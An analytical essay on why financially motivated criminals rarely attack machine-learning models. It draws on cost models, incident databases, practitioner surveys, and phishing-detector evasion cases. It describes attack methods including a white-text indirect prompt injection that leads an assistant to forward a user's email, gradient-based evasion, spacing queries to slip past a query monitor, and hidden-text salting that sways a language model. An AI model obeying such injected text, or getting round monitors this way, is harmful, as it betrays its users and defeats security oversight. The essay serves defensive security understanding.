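# The economics of criminal attacks on AI models and why they are rare

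## How criminals decide what is worth attacking

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such models filter spam, screen card payments and detect malware. Large language models, which are one type, answer questions, write code and operate other software. For about twenty years, researchers in the field of adversarial machine learning have studied how an attacker could corrupt a model, copy it or extract private data from it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of papers on the subject in the thousands and reports that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics.

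Economics offers one explanation for why criminals rarely attack AI models. Criminals who work for money have costs, limited time and other ways to spend it. A technique can work in the laboratory and still pay less than the fraud they already commit.

### Models and the systems around them

Four kinds of attack exploit what a model has learned or computes. *Poisoning* adds data to a model's training set so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. A malware author might add mislabelled files to the collection that trains a virus scanner, so that the scanner lets the author's program through. *Inversion* recovers private training data, or facts about them, from the trained model, as when someone queries a hospital's chatbot until it reproduces a patient's record. The term also covers membership inference, which establishes only that a given person's record was in the training data.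 *Extraction* copies a model's parameters (the numbers set by training) or its abilities by querying it. A company could send a translation service millions of sentences and train its own model on the replies. *Evasion* alters an input so that the model misjudges it, for example by distorting the bank's logo on a phishing page until a detector classifies the page as harmless.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) classify the theft of a model as inversion in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. For an economic account, it helps to separate inversion from model theft, or extraction, because inversion yields personal data and extraction yields a working product, and these sell to different buyers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is ordinary practice if the other model's owner permits it, and a form of extraction if the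 owner's terms forbid it.

*Indirect prompt injection* belongs in a separate category. The attacker tries to override the user's request by hiding instructions in content that an AI system will read. For example, an attacker might use white text on a white web page to instruct an assistant to forward the user's email. The attacker only needs a way to place text where the system will read it, and doesn't need to know anything about the model's training or parameters.

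All of these attacks compete with more ordinary ones, because a model never runs alone. Apruzzese and colleagues describe it as one component of a larger system. Other software prepares the input, and further programs or a human analyst may act on the output. In network intrusion detection, traffic that matches a known signature may never reach a model. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier discusses a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled as a gun, and notes that somebody who broke into the computer could simply swap the two labels. Raff and colleagues argue that tampering with a medical scan to change a model's diagnosis takes considerably more effort than editing the patient's record.

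Schneier also gives a reason the model might sometimes be the better target. An attacker who only sends queries is using the system as its owner intended, though for a different purpose, and this is much safer than breaking into a network. Sending queries may also scale better than breaking into computers one at a time.

### The accounting

A simple sum captures these considerations:

profit = N × (q × s × v − c) − F − L

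Here N is the number of targets the attacker tries, and q is the chance that an attempt works. A successful attempt yields something worth v, and s is the share of that value the attacker can turn into spendable money, a step known as cash-out. Each target costs c, F is the fixed cost of building the attack, and L is the expected cost of getting caught. A rational criminal chooses an attack only if it earns more than the most profitable other use of the same time.

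Two of these terms are easy to underrate, and the first is F. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that computing the altered input for an evasion attack is cheap, while engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious watermark is expensive.

Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that turning access into money is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with stolen passwords needs money mules, people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible route such as Western Union. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before transactions begin to bounce. Herley concludes that the difficulty of recruiting mules limits the password-stealing business, which would explain anecdotal reports that stolen credentials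 sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

The following figures are invented, with L set to zero. They compare a mass phishing campaign with an attempt to recover the private data inside one company's model. That data is worth $20,000, and the attacker can sell only a tenth of it in the second row and all of it in the third.

| Attack | N | q | s × v | c | F | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
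| Mass phishing | 100,000 | 0.001 | $200 | $0.01 | $500 | $18,500 |
| Recovering one model's data, s = 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | $2,000 | $0 | $5,000 | −$4,000 |
| Recovering one model's data, s = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

With perfect cash-out (s = 1), the attack on the model makes money, but the criminal still chooses phishing because it makes more. This assumes both jobs take equally long; otherwise the criminal would compare profit per week. For the attack to earn more than phishing at s = 1, the data would have to be worth more than $47,000. Alternatively, the attacker could accept the poor cash-out rate and reuse the tool on other models. Each further model adds $1,000, so it takes five models to cover the fixed cost and twenty-four to earn more than phishing. The phishing campaign, by contrast, needs only eight victims out of 100,000 to cover its costs.

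### Why many possible attacks never happen

This reasoning predates the current interest in AI. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines why most internet users avoid regular harm even though they choose weak passwords, reuse them and put off updates. If attackers exploited every weakness, nearly everyone would suffer regularly, yet estimates at the time put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5 per cent.

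Their answer depends on how the attacker finds victims. Somebody who is after one particular person can look for that person's weakest point. A criminal who wants money from strangers sends the same attack to a great many people, without knowing which of them have neglected their defences, and has to pay for the failures as well as the successes. Florêncio and Herley write the expected gain as

U = (1 − Pr{SP}) × Σ Pr{eᵢ}Gᵢ − C(N)

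where Pr{SP} is the probability that a service provider such as a bank stops the fraud, Pr{eᵢ} the probability that user i succumbs given the effort eᵢ that the user puts into defence, Gᵢ the gain from that user, and C(N) the cost of reaching N users. The bank's intervention corresponds to part of s above, and C(N) combines the fixed cost with the cost per target. Because the sum runs over everybody, careful users protect careless ones: if enough people resist an attack, it stops paying and the rest escape too.

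Their best-known example is a person who uses the name of a dog as a bank password. Suppose 1 per cent of users do this, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1 per cent of users and the bank username for 1 per cent. The attack then opens one account in a million. If a hundred criminals try it, they all reach the same accounts, and the average return to each falls by a factor of a hundred.

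Criminals may also ignore an attack that works when a better one is available. Researchers had shown how to make a shop's card terminal accept a stolen European card without the right PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to use this attack, since European shops also took American cards, which did not have that protection.

Florêncio and Herley limit their model to attackers who want only money, do not know their victims and cannot tell good targets from bad ones. They exclude revenge, curiosity and the patient, well-funded intrusions that security specialists call advanced persistent threats. They also concentrate on assets that a thief can use only by depriving the owner of them. But when a thief copies data or an AI model, the owner keeps the original, and the copy may be worth more to the thief than the owner loses.

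The argument is also harder to apply to models than to people, because a large company's model is a single, conspicuous target with no crowd of careful neighbours to shield it. An attacker who singles it out will look for the company's weakest point, which, for the reasons Schneier gives, is likely to be ordinary software or a member of staff. Such an attacker also gives up the advantage of scale. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that anyone who spends effort on each victim needs victims of far higher value than average, and must be able to identify them. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley supposes that one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and that the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay. The attacker must then find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among the good targets than among the rest.

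### The work-averse attacker

Fixed costs also explain why criminals keep using old methods. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) studied exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw. An exploit takes skill and time to build but costs little to run afterwards. The income from it shrinks gradually as users install patches. A work-averse attacker therefore keeps using an exploit until it no longer brings in enough, and only then replaces it.

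An earlier working version of the paper, *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, states the condition exactly for an attacker who looks one step ahead. Such an attacker puts off a new exploit indefinitely if

C / (rN) > δ / (λ + δ) × (θ₂ − θ₁)

where C is the cost of developing it, r the average revenue per machine, N the number of machines, δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and λ the rate at which patches arrive. The shares of machines open to attack with and without the new exploit are θ₂ and θ₁. If the new exploit reaches no machine that the old one missed, the right-hand side is zero and any cost at all rules it out.

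From this, Allodi and colleagues predicted that mass attackers would use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. They tested the predictions on records from Symantec, a security company, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. When two attacks on the same machine were 1,000 days apart, the second still used the same exploit about 20 per cent of the time. Internet Explorer was an apparent exception to the first prediction, with attacks on two different flaws in the same version. But the second exploit was the first with its code rearranged and its variables renamed, so it took almost no work to make.

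The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size, since the regressions explain only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines an attack hit. The records also cover only what Symantec's products detected on customers' computers, so they omit attacks that criminals considered and dropped. The pattern doesn't hold for every criminal trade either. Allodi and colleagues contrast web attackers with chip-and-PIN card specialists, who renew their small set of methods quickly.

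The study included no attacks on machine-learning models, so applying its theory to them is an inference, though a natural one. As long as phishing and stolen passwords bring in money, a criminal has little reason to spend money learning to poison a training set. Under the theory, if the cost of developing a new attack fell to zero, this reluctance would disappear, and the attacker would again resemble the all-powerful adversary of older security models, who exploits every flaw.

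### Attacker and defender as players in a game

A third line of work deals with models directly. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) treats evasion as a game in which the attacker picks a method or decides not to attack, and the defender picks which version of a classifier to run. The attacker's payoff has nearly the same form as the sum above. The attacker pays an initial cost, then for each altered input pays the cost of making it and receives a reward if it succeeds or a penalty if it fails.

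Defenders also have to decide whether attacks are common enough to justify protection, because protecting a model can make it less accurate. The usual defence is to include altered inputs in the training data, which in one widely cited image classifier lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. Samsinger and colleagues calculate that the unprotected version makes fewer mistakes overall as long as attackers have tampered with less than about 17 per cent of the inputs. Raff and colleagues reach a similar result with a simpler calculation. If a classifier is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks, a hardened version is worth using only if its accuracy stays above 94.05 per cent, before counting the cost of training it. Both results treat every mistake as equally expensive. Raff and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic where, for instance,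 the money from a fraudulent loan ends up in a jurisdiction that won't help recover it.

Raff and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6 of 28 firms were ready to assign staff to hardening their models. The sample is small, but it suggests that strong defences are not the reason criminals rarely attack.

In *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) extended this approach by putting data into such a game and solving it over a wide range of values. They found that some cheap attacks that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice were feasible choices. These include the universal perturbation, a single alteration that works on many different inputs, and the transfer attack, which the attacker develops on a substitute model, here in only a few steps of computation, and then uses against the real one. In the terms used above, a low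 q matters little when c and F are even lower. They also found that the defender's best response is to hide as much of the infrastructure as possible.

Games of this kind assume that both sides calculate rationally, which is a strong assumption about companies that have never considered the question. The 2021 version also assumes that all attacks cost the same to set up, and that the attacker bears this cost even after deciding not to attack. This leaves out the decision whether to develop an attack at all, which is where the work-averse attacker stops. An attacker who leaves the classifier alone earns nothing in the game, whereas a real criminal would be earning money from some other fraud. The games are therefore more useful for working out which evasion attack a committed attacker would pick than for predicting how many attackers there will be.

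### Attackers who want something other than cash

Here, "criminal" means someone who attacks models for money. Other people attack models too, but the factors that determine whether an attack is worthwhile have different values for them.

A competitor who copies a model doesn't need to turn it into money, because the copy is what they wanted. Their alternative to copying is building their own model, rather than phishing, and Raff and colleagues think building is usually the better choice. Researchers have copied a translation service for one pair of languages, but such services cover more than 100 languages, so copying every pair would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times. A copy also stays behind the original. The argument is weaker when the original would be very expensive to develop and a partial copy is good enough, and Anthropic has accused rival laboratories of copying its model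 Claude through fraudulent accounts.

States can value a secret or an act of sabotage at far more than any black market would pay, and their operatives seldom face arrest at home. In the sum, v rises, s is close to 1 and L shrinks. But states must still weigh an attack against other uses of the same effort. Schneier observes that the US National Security Agency has the skill to hack into everyone's computer but not the budget, so it has to choose its targets.

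Pranksters and vandals find the attack itself rewarding. Allodi and colleagues account for this by counting kudos on hacker forums as revenue, although they cannot measure its value from their data. When Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, Twitter users taught it to produce racist messages. They needed no special tools and had nothing to sell afterwards, so F was close to zero and s did not matter.

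## What the record of real attacks shows

In 2020 the consulting firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples (the altered inputs used in evasion attacks). Apruzzese and colleagues quote this forecast but found little sign that it came true. In August 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, a public archive that then held more than 1,600 reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They also found no evidence of computed adversarial examples among phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector.

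A keyword search will miss some cases, because a journalist who describes a fooled face scanner is unlikely to use either search term. Later counts sort incidents by category instead, and attacks on models are still a small minority, though these counts were not designed to measure crime.

### Incident counts

By March 2026 the database had grown to 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Most of this growth did not come from attacks on models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reports of security flaws, linked 319 of the incidents recorded up to the end of 2024 to companies in its sample. Of these, 26 per cent involved discrimination and toxic output, 25 per cent system failures and 15 per cent misinformation. Less than 10 per cent fell into the categories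 covering model theft and adversarial examples, which means at most 31 incidents in 14 years, by criminals or anyone else. Over the last five of those years, more than half of the AI security and safety papers at four leading conferences dealt with attacks on models.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) reports a similar pattern across 133 incidents in working systems between 2019 and 2025. The most common failures were unreliable outputs and bias.

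Some published totals are far larger, but they count more than real attacks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which tests a well-known ranking of security risks, uses a collection of 7,714 "incidents". Of the 6,639 with a usable label, 6,297 come from three public databases of software flaws. Each entry in these databases records a weakness in a program, and often how to repair it, but doesn't show that anybody exploited the weakness.

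In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, the most recent general assessment, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) report relatively few documented attacks on AI in operation. They say attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and tampering with the software that victims install. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they cite Apruzzese and colleagues and an earlier study by Kathrin Grosse, who is also one of their co-authors. They also find a growing number of incidents involving agents, through routes such as prompt injection and compromised tools, but those do not count here as attacks on the model itself.

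### What practitioners have met

Databases contain only cases that somebody made public. To reach unreported cases, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Why do so?*, anonymously surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, most of them in companies based in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 24 (17.3 per cent) said they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems.

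Only five of the 24 replies described an attack on machine learning, and none of the five clearly involved a criminal after money. Three concerned evasion: one respondent described users who spammed a recruitment system to improve their job search, and two described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The other two concerned poisoning. One was vague, and the other involved workers at a partner company who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Of the remaining 19 replies, six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as hijacked computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

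Respondents who dismissed poisoning or evasion attacks most often said that outsiders could not reach the data. Several also doubted that anyone would bother to attack.

Researchers often assume that attackers have much better access to models than they do in practice. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 and compared their answers with the conditions that published attacks require. One question was how many queries an outsider could send to the respondent's model. The table compares the answers with the number of queries needed in 40 papers on model stealing.

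| Queries | Model-stealing papers needing this many | Practitioners allowing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Most of the attacks in the papers need between 100 and 100,000 queries, while most companies either allow very few or set no limit. About 29 per cent of respondents allowed at least 100 queries.

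The gap is wider for poisoning. In 13 of 16 papers from an earlier review, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, and in the other three the share was higher. In the survey, 71.6 per cent of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6 per cent said the data was public. An attacker can still plant material at a public source before a company collects it, but 30.3 per cent of respondents used no public data, and 20.4 per cent took less than a tenth of their data from public sources. Some attacks need only a very small share of the data, and these matter more in practice than the attacks in the typical paper.

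*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack that makes generous assumptions about what the attacker knows. The attack lets a hospital employee hide improper access to a patient's records from an anomaly-detection model. In one version, the employee must know roughly 30 per cent of the week's access log, or some 24,700 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe only 140 requests. Someone on the IT staff might have the whole log, but could probably bypass the model altogether.

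All six kinds of attack that Grosse and colleagues examined were possible at some of the companies, so restricted access explains only part of the scarcity. They also found no correlation between what respondents knew about AI security and how much access outsiders had. Companies seem to keep their models and data closed for other reasons, with protection from attackers as a side effect that could disappear if business needs changed. The survey excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Anyone can query a public chatbot, and its makers train it on text from the web, so the figures probably understate how exposed today's language models are.

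### Who carried out the published attacks

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations have no immediate need for hardened models. They rate each kind of attack by how likely it is and whether a cheaper defence exists. They consider poisoning unrealistic in most cases, because it is often ineffective in tests and a company can attach a cryptographic signature to each training example, which exposes any later change. They recommend defending against inversion with differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated randomness so that outputs reveal little about any one record.

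Raff and colleagues accept that evasion is realistic, because the attacker only needs to submit inputs and watch the results. But they cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for attackers who knew everything about the model. Retraining a model every quarter makes an attacker's work outdated, and a company can also restrict who may query it. Hardening a model can multiply the computation needed for training by 100 to more than 1,000. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products.

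The likelihoods in this argument, including the value near zero for poisoning, are the researchers' own judgements, so they are not evidence that poisoning is rare. The evidence is eight cases. Raff and colleagues took most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American non-profit MITRE, and added some from widely cited papers. The table sorts the cases by who carried out the attack and adds the chatbot Tay, which Raff and colleagues left out.

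| Who acted | Target | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Cylance virus scanner | Added text from the scanner's list of trusted programs to malicious files |
| Researchers | Proofpoint spam filter | Built a copy of the filter from data it left in emails, then tested messages on the copy |
| Researchers | Machine translation service | Copied its ability in one pair of languages |
| Researchers | Face recognition | Wore a hat with a printed pattern that prevented recognition |
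| Researchers | Voice login | Played a sound that made the system accept the wrong speaker |
| Outsiders who reported the flaw | Face-recognition company | Found its code and training data on a badly configured server |
| Criminals | Chinese government tax system | Passed a face check with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million |
| A competitor (alleged) | Google Search | Microsoft's Bing copied search results, according to Google |
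| Pranksters | Microsoft's Tay | Taught it to produce racist messages |

The only criminals in the table used the model to commit invoice fraud. They did not need to compute an alteration for a particular model, because a moving image of the right face was enough. The false identities let them invoice the government. Raff and colleagues think fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of the fraud. Microsoft denied Google's account of what Bing had done, and the copying had little visible effect on Google's market share.

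Raff and colleagues say they looked specifically for poisoning by attackers without full inside knowledge and found no example. They classify two cases as poisoning, the hat and the badly configured server, but mention no planted training data in describing either. They omitted Tay because people manipulated it by hand. That makes sense in a paper about algorithmic attacks, but it excludes the cheap, manual attacks we would expect on economic grounds.

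The eight cases are also old. The article appeared in October 2025, but Raff and colleagues first circulated it in June 2023, and none of the eight involves a large language model. ATLAS has since grown. The security company Trend Micro counted 31 accepted case studies when it added its own, which documents a way into AI infrastructure through cloud software. By November 2025 there were 42, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 20 new ones from a phase of work that ended in April 2026, with expanded coverage of agents and language models. They also describe a new filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. As long as companies and researchers can submit their own demonstrations, growth in the number of case studies does not by itself show that crime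 is increasing.

### What criminals attacked in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, and on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which can see break-ins that never reach a public database. The report calls frontier models "highly resilient to direct compromise" and says attackers have found no breakthrough method of getting past the models' core security. Google has an interest in this conclusion because it sells such a model. The conclusion also doesn't cover the smaller classifiers that banks and security companies use, which are the usual targets in research on evasion.

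The analysts did see criminals attack the software around the models. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several widely used programming tools, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to different AI providers. The group planted code that stole cloud keys and other credentials from the computers where developers built their software. It then cashed out by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs that already knew how to turn access into money.

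Criminals know about AI and are willing to use it. Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes a group that planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw on a large scale, and its analysts are highly confident that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the attack code. The code bypassed two-factor authentication in a server management tool, but only if the attacker already had a valid password. These criminals adopted the new technology quickly because a familiar kind of break-in took less work with it.

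### Attacks that nobody notices or reports

All this evidence could undercount attacks, because an attack enters the record only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and tells others.

Practitioners often cannot tell an attack from a malfunction. One respondent to the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues described something like poisoning, in which a very common family of malware had distorted a detection model. The cause was a badly configured filter. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50 and carried too little information, so the researchers discarded the question.

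Reporting is incomplete too. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that 36 per cent of 264 AI companies had no public channel for reporting security flaws. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2024) announced a website where organisations can share sanitised accounts of AI incidents, in an attempt to collect cases that companies would not publish. European law will only partly help. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the duty to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act applies only when there is harm, so a company that finds a compromised agent before it has caused any need not report it under that rule.

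How much this matters depends on the attack. A theft of money is hard to overlook, because the victim's accounts no longer balance, but the victim may misread the method. A bank that loses money to a payment its fraud model should have stopped will record a fraud, and may never ask whether the thief tested the model first. The counts may therefore understate how common simple evasion is. More elaborate evasion should leave traces. Eykholt and colleagues found that the probing evasion attacks require looks very different from normal use, so a company could detect it by examining its logs. Extraction by mass querying can be detected in the same way.

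Inversion is easier to miss, because the owner still has the data and a short series of queries may look like ordinary use. But to profit, the attacker has to sell the records or use them against the people they describe. Either can be discovered, although investigators might then blame a conventional data breach.

If practitioners noticed only one attack in five, which is plausible, the five cases in the 2022 survey would represent about 25 attacks, roughly the number of respondents who reported a circumvention of any kind. Attacks on models would then be uncommon rather than very rare, but this would not show that criminals make money from them.

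The objection is strongest for poisoning. A model with a hidden backdoor behaves normally until it meets the attacker's trigger, which may be long after the backdoor was planted. The AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone notices a gradual compromise. A spy or saboteur could leave a backdoor unused for years, but a criminal earns nothing from it until the trigger produces a payment, a leak or a missed detection, and at that point the victim has a reason to investigate.

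## Phishing pages that fool image classifiers

Criminals do regularly attack one kind of model, the kind that detects phishing pages. A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank, shop or email provider to collect passwords, and security companies use machine learning to find and block such pages. A blocked page earns nothing, so criminals have a financial reason to get past the model. Apruzzese and colleagues examined how phishers did this to one commercial detector in 2022, and found tricks that need little more than an image editor.

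### How the detector works

The detector analyses a screenshot of the web page with several image classifiers. One identifies the logo, another makes a visual comparison, and another looks for password forms. Roughly speaking, a page with a bank's logo and a login form is suspicious if its address doesn't belong to the bank. The system turns the results into a score and, if the score is clear, blocks or allows the page automatically. If not, a human analyst decides, and the company uses the verdict to improve the models.

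A phisher never sees the classifier's score. To find out whether a page evaded detection, the phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait to see whether its address appeared on the blocklist.

### What a gradient-based attack involves

Academic research on evasion has concentrated on a more mathematical method. It starts with an input x that a model M classifies correctly and adds a change ε to get x′ = x + ε. If x′ still belongs to the same class as x but M misclassifies it, x′ is an adversarial example. Here, x′ would still be a phishing page, but the detector would classify it as harmless.

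The gradient shows the attacker which change to make. It measures, for every pixel, how much the model's error would grow if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Eykholt and colleagues set out the standard method, projected gradient descent, which repeats this step:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Clip(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α × sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)))

J is the model's error, y is the correct label, and α is the step size. Clip keeps every pixel close to its original value so that a person looking at the picture doesn't notice the changes.

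Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. An attacker who doesn't have them can estimate the gradient from the answers to many queries, or train a substitute model and attack that. Eykholt and colleagues ran 100 attacks of each kind on a small image classifier. An attack took about 7 queries on average with the parameters and about 63 without them. Because the queries within one attack are nearly identical, a simple monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 caught 59 of the 100 attacks that used the parameters and 76 of the 100 that didn't. Attackers can get around the monitor by sending harmless queries in between, but they have to pay for the extra queries and guess how far back the monitor looks.

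### A hundred suspicious pages

The commercial detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues concentrated on the 40 sites that phishers imitated most, and found 9,174 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The detector had marked the discarded pages as uncertain because they looked unlike anything in its training data, for instance because a company had introduced a new logo.

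| Trick | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Altered company name in the logo ("company name style") | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used several tricks. Six pages, for example, had neither a logo nor a company name. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used such methods for decades. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd".

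Apruzzese and colleagues think these tricks have little in common with gradient-based attacks, but say they cannot be certain because only the attacker knows how a particular page was made. In a February 2023 talk, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The sample also limits the study, because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. The detector would have confidently classified a perfect adversarial example as harmless, so no analyst would have looked at it. The study is therefore strong evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but weaker evidence that those are the only methods they use.

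### Why query counts mislead

A 2021 contest gives a better idea of how much human effort evasion takes. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to rewrite the code so that the pages looked the same but got past seven detectors. Each query returned a detector's estimate of the probability that the page was phishing, and the page got past that detector if the estimate was below 0.1. The organisers ranked contestants by successful evasions and then by how few queries they used. Four teams achieved a perfect score within the contest's 42 days.

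| Queries | Team | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | Two researchers from Kaspersky, a security company | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 343 | Unknown | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 608 | One person | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 9,982 | Unknown, probably automated | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Researchers often measure the effort of an attack in queries. The winners used the fewest, but they were also the last to finish. They had first considered training a copy of the detectors, which would have taken many queries but might have taken less work. The contest rewarded attacks that used few queries, so when they saw that a rival had needed only a few hundred, they used their knowledge of web code to rewrite the pages by hand instead. A criminal would want to save time rather than queries.

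If everyone worked every day until they finished, the winners spent 84 person-days and the person in third place spent 12. The extra 72 person-days would be worthwhile only if each of the 288 queries the winners saved was worth a quarter of a day's work. This probably overstates the winners' effort, since they submitted nothing until day 31. Counting only the last 12 days, each query would still have to be worth 20 minutes of work.

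Expertise was also more effective than elaborate methods in a 2020 malware contest. The winning defence stopped 77 per cent of the malicious programs that contestants submitted, and included a layer to counter attackers who probe the detector with queries. The winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past it and every other detector by embedding the malware in another program.

Researchers rarely count this kind of work. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 27 per cent did not mention costs. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none of the measurements included human effort.

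### Probing a system with four layers

Defenders can make queries expensive. Facebook's spam defences have four layers, and a spammer has to get through all of them.

The automation layer checks for scripts and bots. It blocks anyone who sends many queries in a short time, and the attacks that Eykholt and colleagues describe require doing so. An attacker who slows down enough to look human needs more time for each query.

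The spammer also needs an account to post anything. The *access* layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen, so each batch of probes uses up accounts that the spammer has to create or buy.

The *activity* layer compares an account's behaviour with that of ordinary users, such as how quickly it acts and how it interacts with other people. Spammers find ordinary behaviour hard to imitate because few people buy what they sell, such as fake sunglasses, so they have to post much more than ordinary users to make any money. A spammer who posted rarely could get through, but would earn very little.

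Only the application layer, which few posts reach, examines the content with the kind of image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack.

Facebook also gives spammers poor information to learn from. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer blocked them. The system may delete the post, ban the user, ask for a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) or wait, and it may respond differently to the same post each time. It may also lower the limit on how much a suspicious account can post.

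Suppose, for illustration, that Facebook bans an account after ten suspicious posts. The third-place contestant's 608 queries would then use up 61 accounts, and the 9,982 automated queries would use up 999. The automated attack could easily be the more expensive one on Facebook, unlike in the contest.

### The tool costs more than the calculation

Konstantin Berlin of Sophos made his remark about the cost of engineering a varied attack tool during a public exchange in July 2022 with Battista Biggio, who studies attacks on models. Berlin also predicted that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within a few hours if somebody used them on a large scale, and the attacker would then have to rewrite the tool. Biggio replied that the research was meant to expose weaknesses in the models and that researchers had never claimed to defeat a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues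 think the two sides had different attackers in mind. Sophos worries about mass attacks, while many papers are about a single subtle one.

Phishers can avoid most of the engineering work by buying tools that someone else has built. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) describes phishing kits, ready-made templates for building fake pages quickly, often with features for avoiding detection. A developer who sold a kit with gradient-based evasion could spread the fixed cost over many customers. But the customers' pages would share any pattern the tool left, and a security company that learned to recognise it could block them all at once.

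Kits can also keep the page away from the model. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026), which tests a screenshot-based detector, reports that some kits recognise automated browsers and show them a bland page. Others show the fake login form only after a click or a short delay, when the detector has already taken its screenshot. A page that imitates no particular brand also escapes a detector that looks for copied brands. None of these methods requires knowing how the classifier works.

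### Hidden text in phishing emails

Phishers use similar tricks on the models that read email. They hide harmless text in a message, for example in white letters or a font of size zero, so that a filter reads it but the recipient doesn't see it. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, which draws on monitoring between March 2024 and July 2025, calls this hidden text salting. In one English phishing email, hidden French words confused Microsoft's language detection. Analysts at Talos, Cisco's threat research group, also tested the trick on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model. A short hidden passage changed the model's description of an email's intent from "neutral" to "positive".

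Making such text different in every message used to take some effort. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million emails with hidden filler between April and July 2026, and points out that generative AI produces endless variations for free. This reduces part of the cost Berlin described, but hiding text can itself make a message look suspicious. Talos found hidden content much more often in spam than in legitimate mail.

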